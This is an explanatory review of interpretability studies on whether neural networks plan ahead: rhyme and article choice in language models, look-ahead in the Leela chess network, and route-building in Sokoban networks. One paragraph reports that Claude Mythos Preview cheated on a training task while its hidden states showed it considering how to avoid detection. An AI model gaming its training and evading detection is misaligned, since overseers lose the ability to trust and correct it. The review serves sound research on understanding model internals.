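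When they applied this to the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model was using this information, the researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned both versions back into hidden states, took the difference Δ between them, and added it to the real hidden state *h* at the line break only:

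*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their edit didn't produce a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be only partly preserved in the translation.

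The descriptions are weaker evidence than the steering. The copy that writes them is a capable language model, so it could infer "rabbit" from a hidden state that encoded only a carrot, a hungry animal and a rhyme. It also makes things up. Its description of this hidden state mentioned a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

Another difficulty is that Opus 4.6 came out after the couplet had become well known. Perrigo's article in TIME, for example, had printed it in full. Without steering, the model also wrote the same second line as Haiku, word for word. Opus 4.6 may therefore have remembered the line from its training data, in which case the representation of "rabbit" at the line break would be part of recalling a text, not composing one. The steering still shows that the representation affects what comes next, but new couplets would test planning better. This objection applies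 less to the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers changed a planned "fight" to "light", because it used a different first line.

Anthropic also used the new method while auditing Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in the five cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, that language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it. These cases may not show forward planning, because the descriptions suggest that the model represented the user as a foreign speaker, and it could have selected the language on that basis only when it began its answer. The cause was faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

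*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that descriptions of its hidden states showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. Of the findings from these audits, this comes closest to planning in the ordinary sense. If it is accurate, the model was planning internally for how others would react to its actions, which goes well beyond preparing a rhyme. But Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong about a model's reasoning, and that such errors are much harder to catch than an invented detail like a white jacket.

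## Interventions on open-weight models: articles and rhymes

Outside researchers can intervene on the hidden states of open-weight models and compare models that share a design but differ in size. Since 2025, several groups have done this with rhyming couplets and with a smaller test, the choice between "a" and "an". They largely agree about the articles. One group calls rhyme planning universal in such models, while another found a planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models.

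### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They had Claude draft 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Each description should lead a model to write an article and then a particular noun, and the correct article was "an" for 105 of them. They put one completed example before each description because the models didn't otherwise continue the text as intended.

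Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but accuracy on "an" depended on size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a" where "an" was correct. The share of correct "an"s then rose steadily with size and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters. The results were similar on a test in which a model reads that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and has to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are". All the models got "are" right, but only those with at least 8 billion parameters reliably got "is" right.

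The small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number nearly every time, while the models with 14 and 32 billion weights often changed the number to match it, usually writing "1" after "is". So the small models could work out the number but didn't use it one word earlier to choose the verb, which would have lowered their loss.

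To find out how the successful models choose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs like those for Claude, using transcoders that each stand in for one MLP layer. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for "an", features for accounting were active at "is", before the model had written anything. These activated features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features for saying "a" or "an", leading to the output "an". As in Claude, the model seemed to represent the planned word with the same features it ordinarily uses for that word.

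They then tested whether the planned word affects the choice of article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activate it most. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model had got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing them made a correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it far more likely. Neither change did much on prompts that called for "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a reason to write "an". As a control, they made the same changes to random features. Boosting those didn't help, although zeroing them occasionally hurt performance.

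Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When these models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they correctly wrote "an". So they can already use a planned noun to choose the article, but they often don't represent the noun early enough. The smallest models rarely had any planning features active, and the largest model had many whether or not it chose the right article.

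### Could the model do this without planning?

The features for "accountant" might instead raise the probability of "an" directly. Because the two words often occur together, the vector that a feature for "accountant" adds to the hidden state might resemble the one that the network reads as "an". If some other mechanism raised both articles wherever a noun is due, this resemblance would be enough to select the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. When they boosted the same features while a model was writing children's stories, it often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The planning features therefore seem to act mostly through the intermediate features for saying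 an article.

Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" involves no more planning than writing the first piece of "accountant". They reply that "there is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a single unit. That is a reasonable argument for the number task, but they didn't test the idea directly for articles, and some models may well treat common pairs such as "an apple" as units.

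Planning was also less reliable in Spanish, where a model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). No Qwen3 model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few such features were active. In Chinese, which Qwen3 handles well, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten such sentences and swapped the planning features of one for those of another. The smallest model then wrote the other sentence's measure word in 20% of cases, and the largest did so in 52%. Direct effects were about half as strong, so in some cases the noun may promote its measure word without an intermediate step.

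The Qwen3 models in these experiments were all instruction-tuned, but the ability to look one word ahead doesn't depend on that tuning. The versions with only pretraining wrote "an" correctly slightly more often than the tuned ones at every size from 1.7 billion weights upwards. They did much worse on "is", perhaps because that task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. Hanna and Ameisen compared only the models' outputs here, so their results don't show that the pretrained models used the same features. Still, models trained only to predict text evidently learn to take the next noun into account. As with GPT-3's articles, this is evidence against cognitive myopia but not against prediction myopia.

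### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same choice without transcoders, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that should lead to each. For each pair they computed a steering vector from the hidden states at one token near the end of the question:

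s = 1.5 × (average for "heart" questions − average for "eye" questions).

They added this vector at that one token, in one layer, when the model read a new question whose answer was "an eye". The model became more likely to answer "heart" and shifted from "an" toward "a". The shift in articles appeared in all 23 models. On questions that pointed strongly to one noun, steering produced the other noun only a fraction as often as the model normally gave it. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either "elephant" or "whale" could answer.

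The article comes before the noun, so this is evidence that the models choose the article to suit an upcoming noun. It is less clear that the steering vector contains an answer the model has already chosen. A vector built from questions about whales and elephants must also contain much of the subject matter of those questions, such as the sea, so adding it could change how the model understands the question.

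In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changed a planned number directly or only through the verb before it. In one question, there were 7 keys but 4 were lost, and the prompt began the answer with "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have affected the number as well as the verb. But this question was one of the most favourable. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 in only 9% of cases, and it never changed a 1 to a 3.

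### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

For rhyme, Maar and colleagues chose ten sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and had Claude write 105 first lines ending in each. They used 85 lines per sound to compute steering vectors and the other 20 to test them, sampling 50 second lines for each test line. Again they steered at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and chose the position and layer that worked best for each model.

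Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Almost every model wrote the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed correctly. The clear exceptions were two small pretrained models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares for its end by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model finish what was left. A couplet about a house of reddish brick, for example, becomes "And stood for years, enduring every". If this line leads up to "trick", a model should still write that word fairly often without seeing the first line. In all 23 models, the finished lines had the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers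 estimated from how often the other sounds turned up. Lines that the models had written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion weights.

They also looked for the parts of the network that apply the rhyme. In four couplets written by Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. Throughout the second line, both heads attended to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affected the output only at certain points, usually near the end.

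Steering towards a particular word worked less well than steering towards a sound. When the researchers tried to make the models end a line in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a particular word emerges only in larger models.

### Looking up the rhyme near the end of the line

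Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical view after studying the Qwen3 models. They used Qwen3-32B to write 985 first lines on 43 topics, partly to avoid couplets that the models might have memorised. Then they had each model write second lines, and used a pronouncing dictionary to compare the final sounds of each pair. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. For example, it followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit". The smallest models often didn't rhyme.

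Their attribution graphs show little sign of planning when the larger models begin the second line. A few words before the end, features that detect the approaching end of the line become active. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active, and copy the sound forward. The model then writes a word that fits.

When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for the approaching end of a line, starting early in a couplet's second line, most models rhymed more than two tokens early. One model wrote "Beneath the gray lay stray", as though it had to rhyme several times. When they suppressed these features, the rhyming rate fell below 20% on couplets that the models normally rhymed correctly. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged the model.

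They then reduced the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the rhyme features from a couplet with a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Since it rhymed only 60% of the time without intervention, they count this as forward planning in the larger models.

A test of backward planning compared the steered line with the original as a lead-up to the new rhyme. With the last word removed from each line, the model had to supply it while being steered towards the new sound. It found the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the steered one. So although steering changed the words in the middle of the line, the new words didn't help the model reach the new rhyme.

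The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed some signs of shorter-range planning. In a minority of couplets, features for the final word became active before the model wrote it, and the words leading up to it had to fit it, as in "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued sentences from children's stories. Some continuations then contained phrases such as "had a recurring dream", in which the word before "dream" prepares for it. But at most 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the intended word, made sense and had suitable preparation.

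### Where the rhyme is kept

Ma and Rui asked where in the network the rhyme is represented when it affects the second line. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. Their probes for the coming rhyme word were generally more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and the difference tended to grow with model size. In Gemma 3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families only the largest model had a clear difference.

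For activation patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". After "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the words "and hoped that", one model normally continues toward a rhyme with "fright". When they replaced the hidden state at "fright" with the one at "fear", it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Replacing the hidden state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence almost never produced this rhyme.

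Patching the rhyme word in all layers at once changed the rhyme in 76% of samples for Qwen3-32B, 75% for Llama-3.1-70B and 85% for Gemma-3-27B. Patching the line break in all layers changed the rhyme in 67% of samples for Gemma-3-27B but in at most 7% for each of the other 13 models.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers and mostly stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33 (confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced the shift between positions to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. No single head had a measurable effect, but replacing the output of all five at the line break changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, where a changed rhyme word could act only through these heads, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples, or 90% of the peak. The same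 test with random heads had no effect.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which belongs to a family that Ma and Rui didn't test. Their results suggest that Gemma 3 27B has two routes to the rhyme. When they blocked attention to either the line break or the rhyme word, the model still planned fairly well, and it lost the rhyme only when they blocked both.

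### Particular words in smaller models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter definition of planning to Gemma 2 2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a hidden state into interpretable features, much as a transcoder does. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a particular later word and suppressing it changes the next token, changes something between that token and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

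Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Gemma model the carrot couplet from the Claude study, and it finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions. Some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word. The researchers conclude that Gemma improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude planned its own.

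The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. The researchers classified 13 of the 60 simple programming problems it had solved as planning and 11 as improvisation, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one problem, the program had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, eight tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

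Some of their cases are less convincing. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, they traced the plan for a "2" in the formula to the network's first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" appears to come before the words that name the problem, and attention only runs backwards, so the hidden state there couldn't contain a plan for this formula. Evidently, suppressing a feature strongly enough can meet the conditions even when there is no plan at that point.

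The purely pretrained version of Gemma solved all 11 problems that the tuned version had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned version had solved by planning. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans and doesn't create the ability to plan. The sample is small and includes only problems the tuned model could solve, which favours the tuned model.

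In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* Jacopin intervened on transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. His prompts were four-line verses that lacked only the final word. In one, he suppressed the features for the expected rhyme, injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn and measured the probability that the model would write "around" next. The probability was 46% when he injected the feature at the last position and close to zero when he injected it anywhere else. The model predicts the missing word at the last position, so the experiment shows that these models can take up a word at that point, but not that they chose one earlier. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin stopped calling the last position a planning site and reported that changes at the line break had no effect in these models.

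### Why the studies disagree

The table summarises the results, with B for billions of weights.

| Study | Models | Task | Intervention | Where it worked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | "a"/"an" and "is"/"are" | Zeroing or boosting features | Last word of the prompt | Planning one word ahead, reliable only in larger models |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Answers to questions | Steering one token | End of the question | Planning in every model |
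| Maar and colleagues | The same 23 | Couplets | Steering one token | Rhyme word, and the line break in two Gemma models | Forward and backward planning in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Couplets | Swapping rhyme features | Rhyme word | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Couplets | Patching hidden states | Rhyme word, and the line break in Gemma 3 27B | One planning site at the line break |
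| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One couplet | Suppressing features | Immediately before the last word | Improvisation |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 60 programming problems | Suppressing features | Varied | 13 planning, 11 improvisation |
| *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Last word of a verse | Suppressing and injecting features | Last token of the prompt | Late commitment, nothing at the line break |

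Much of the disagreement comes from what the hidden state at the first line's rhyme word contains. If the line ends in "fright", that state contains the word the model has just read. Suppose a model has no plan and looks back for a sound to match only when it reaches the end of the second line. If researchers have replaced "fright" with "fear" in that state, the model will find "fear" and rhyme with it, because the intervention changed its representation of the input.

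The layers where these interventions worked support this reading. Ma and Rui give examples of successful patches in the first layer or two, where a hidden state contains little beyond the word itself, so patching it is close to editing the prompt. Steering at the rhyme word in the 23 models also typically worked in the lower layers. Such results still count as forward planning under the definitions in use, because an early representation causes a later word. But any model that rhymes has to use the rhyme word somehow, so this evidence does little to distinguish models that plan from models that improvise.

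An effect at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own. But the state there may contain only a copy of the rhyme word's sound. In Gemma 3 27B, three of the five heads attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word, and the MLP layers at the line break played no measurable part in the transfer. This looks more like copying the rhyme to the line break than choosing an ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for the particular words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Among the open models, the best evidence that a particular word is chosen that early is the attempt to steer Gemma 3 27B between "night" and "light", which used a single test line.

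The claim that planning is universal therefore rests mostly on backward planning, which the two main studies tested differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the remaining words hinted at the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, steered the model towards the new rhyme and tested whether the changed words made the model any more likely to produce it. As a made-up example, suppose "bathed in a golden" leads to "light" 30% of the time without any first line, and other lines lead to an "-ight" word 3% of the time. By the first test, this is clear backward planning. But a model already steered towards "-ight" may produce a suitable word after almost any line, so the second test could show no difference.

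Maar and colleagues judged rhymes by checking endings against word lists for their ten sounds, while Hanna and Ameisen used a pronouncing dictionary on 985 varied lines. Nainani and colleagues counted a rhyme as planned only if they found a feature for the exact word the model wrote, so a model that had settled on a sound but not yet on a word would probably count as improvising.

The results fit together fairly well if most of these models keep the rhyme available from the first line and prepare for it only over the last few words. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B mattered mostly near the end of the line, and Qwen3's rhyme circuit became active there. A few words of preparation, as in "in the night", would also make a model more likely to return to the original rhyme when the line's last word is removed. This counts as backward planning, but it is a much weaker ability than choosing an ending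 and building a whole line around it. Improvising most of the line has little disadvantage for a model, because the rhyme word stays in the context and attention can find it at any time.

### What grows with size

Within a family, larger models usually do better on these tests. In Qwen3, the ability to choose "an" in advance is missing at 1.7 billion weights but reliable at 14 billion. The effect of patching the rhyme word rises from 1% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 76% in the largest. That rise probably reflects rhyming ability as much as planning, since a model that seldom rhymes can't often switch to a new rhyme.

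Size alone doesn't explain where a model stores the rhyme. Patching the line break had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in any of these studies, and no effect in Gemma 3 12B, but steering at the line break worked in the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui leave open whether design or training makes the difference. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways of reducing its loss, and that it learns this separately for each task. Ordinary text requires choosing an article far more often than rhyming, so a small model might well learn to plan for articles but not for rhymes.

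Instruction tuning may also matter. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed more reliably than purely pretrained ones and scored higher on their measures of planning. They also found evidence of planning in the pretrained models, which is consistent with the results for "a" and "an".

All of these models, released in 2024 and 2025, are small compared with the ones people now use and far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it can't be compared with the others on size. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't study harder cases of planning, such as reasoning that works back from a hinted answer, because Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights struggle with such tasks. They also switched off Qwen3's written reasoning, which suits a study of latent planning but differs from how people use the strongest models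 on hard problems.

If the trend within Qwen3 continues, larger models should plan more often and further ahead, and the results for Claude are consistent with this. The weak or negative results for rhyme in open models are a poor guide to what today's models can do. Few large open models have transcoders, which limits the most detailed kind of study. But patching and steering require no auxiliary network, so researchers with enough computing power could repeat the couplet experiments on much larger open models.

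## Look-ahead in networks that play games

Look-ahead is easier to test in chess puzzles than in poetry, because a puzzle often has only one winning line of play. Researchers know the winning move, the opponent's best reply and the move after that before they examine the network, so they can test whether it represents those moves and whether its choice depends on them. A line of verse could end in many different words, so researchers studying a language model don't know beforehand which one to look for.

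### A chess engine without its search program

In Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, a transformer normally proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses its output to explore the positions that could follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the search and studies only the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move. The network produces these probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. Without search, Leela plays worse than the best humans but far better than most amateurs.

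The network has 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, but its input is a board position instead of text. It keeps a hidden state for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. The final score for a move depends only on the hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves in the hidden states of the squares those moves involve.

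"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela, a neural network that plays chess, on puzzles meant to be too hard for simple rules of thumb. It starts with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a record of the best play that follows. It discards a puzzle if a tiny version of Leela, with 390,000 weights, gives more than 10% probability to any of the moves the winning side has to find. It also discards puzzles that the full network doesn't solve and those in which the opponent's reply isn't obvious, which leaves about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

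### Information on the squares of later moves

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn. They chose a change that made the winning move fail but hardly affected the tiny network's output, so that detecting the difference would take more sophisticated calculation. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the hidden state at one square and layer with the corresponding one from the altered puzzle.

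Replacing the state at the altered square had the largest effect in the early layers, and replacing the state at the winning move's landing square had the largest effect in the last layers. In between, the most important square was often the landing square of the player's next move after the winning move, which is h4 in the example. Replacing its hidden state at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other 61 squares, the largest reduction in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

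Information about the follow-up has to reach the first move's square to influence the choice. When the researchers patched each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, L12H12 (the twelfth head in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. This head often moves information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the single attention weight connecting those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

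Other heads attend along the paths that a particular kind of piece can take. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network computes what a rook could do on h4, it might well use the rook heads. They therefore blocked the relevant piece's heads from reading the follow-up's landing square, except for the connection between that square and the one the piece came from. This lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with further moves to come. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

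Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square. It compares squares in the way an attention head does. If *t* is the first move's landing square, the score for each square *y* is

*h*ᵧᵀ Uᵀ V *h*ₜ + c,

where *h* stands for a hidden state and training sets U, V and c. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of Leela. The untrained copy still contains the board in scrambled form, so the comparison shows that the probe didn't simply work out the answer from the position.

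These results are good evidence that Leela uses look-ahead in some positions, because the interventions show that information about future moves affects which move it chooses. But they apply only to difficult puzzles that the network solves. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to take a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also don't have a full account of the algorithm, and they tested only one line of play in each puzzle.

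### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh when counting both sides' moves. Probes were less accurate at predicting the landing squares of more distant moves, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, so this move seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network can look.

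The effects also depended on which moves landed on the same square. The fifth move's square mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It mattered little when the player's fifth move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. Cruz found the same ordering for the third move and a weaker version for the seventh. He concludes that the network probably uses similar mechanisms at different distances, which would be more efficient than learning separate rules for each turn.

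Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. From about four million puzzles, he selected some 600 in which Leela gave two different first moves roughly equal probability and the play after each was predictable. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two. The effects were small, however, and some groups had only a few dozen puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report parallel reasoning in Leela, after splitting its MLP and attention layers into sparse features.

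Even so, Cruz acknowledges that he can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network may have learned that certain arrangements of pieces go with certain sequences of moves. The results for the piece heads suggest that it does at least some calculation, because it seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. It could also do both, recognising a familiar sequence and then checking whether it works in the current position.

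### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela to show which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. The playing strength of these choices rose slowly through the middle layers and sharply from around layer 11.

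They found many puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead experiments showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on the forgotten puzzles. The network still represented the later moves of the correct line, and patching the squares of those moves still lowered the probability of the right move.

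The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles. To test whether a general preference for safe play was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from concepts such as king safety. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Safe play is usually sensible, so training can strengthen this preference even though it causes mistakes in rare positions.

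This also complicates the evidence for planning in language models. A plan can be present and make a particular output more likely without determining the network's final output, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from extra time

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for each box it placed on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its training was model-free, so it had no separate simulator of the game for trying out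 moves.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its hidden states from one step to the next, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move. Showing it the opening position repeatedly, without carrying out the moves it chose, gave it extra computation. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the improvement was larger on harder puzzles. In the puzzles that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

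The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the rest of the puzzle, and they were right more than 90% of the time even 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and more accurate during the thinking steps. To test whether the network used the plan, the researchers edited the hidden states to change the direction the probe predicted. The box then moved in the new direction in about 49% of cases. The network tended not to follow changes that would have left a box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted an intervention as successful if it produced any one of the three other directions.

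A similar probe for the player's own movements was fairly accurate, but editing the representation it read changed the player's action only 7% of the time, or 21% by a looser measure.

The network also walked in circles, mostly in the first few steps of a puzzle, even though it lost 0.1 points per step. The researchers suspected that it did this to gain time to compute. The plan improved faster during these cycles than at comparable points outside them, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it replaced much of the walking with waiting. Reinforcement learning had produced a network that gives up a little reward now for a better plan later, although a few of the cycles may have been accidental.

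### How the network builds and revises a route

In a separate study of a similar network, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They probed the network's hidden states for the directions in which the player and the boxes would move, and compared these probes with others that received only the board. The hidden-state probes did much better, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle from the position. The best-known decoding studies of language models lacked this kind of baseline.

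The probes showed how the network's plans developed over time. In one example, the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which target a box should go to, or extended a route backwards from the target. It often worked on several parts of the plan at once. Bush and colleagues also steered the network to form and carry out different plans by changing the representations that the probes had found. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

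In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The hidden states hold 96 numbers for each square. By inspection, the researchers found that 59 of these represent future movement, and called them path channels. For example, a high value in one path channel might mean that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the number of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

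The network builds routes by spreading these values across the board. One set of weights copies a "push right" value to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. Another set copies it in the opposite direction. Routes can therefore grow forwards from a box and backwards from a target until they meet. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

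Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase the part leading to the dead end. A different branch can then replace it. In one test, the network extended a route from the target into a wall, erased that part and found another way to the box. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. Where two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's value and the stronger one wins.

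In their 2024 study, the first group found no sign that the network generated several complete plans, evaluated each and picked the best, though they had little confidence in this negative result. The later findings suggest why a choice between plans might have been hard to detect. The network chooses between pieces of route on individual squares while it is still building those pieces.

The network's preferences also differ slightly from the training reward. Each step loses 0.1 points, so the reward favours short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because routes grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first. When the researchers wrote most of two routes into its hidden state, leaving two squares to add to each, the network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer,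 a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and consider the mismatch harmless. Their description depends on treating the path values as a rough evaluation of routes, which they say resembles a normal value function only in some respects.

### Where the Sokoban plan breaks down

The researchers trained the network only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, counting the border of walls. Its output layers accept only that size, so to test it on larger boards they replaced those layers with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state. The network then solved some much larger puzzles. On simple zigzag puzzles, however, it solved every board up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

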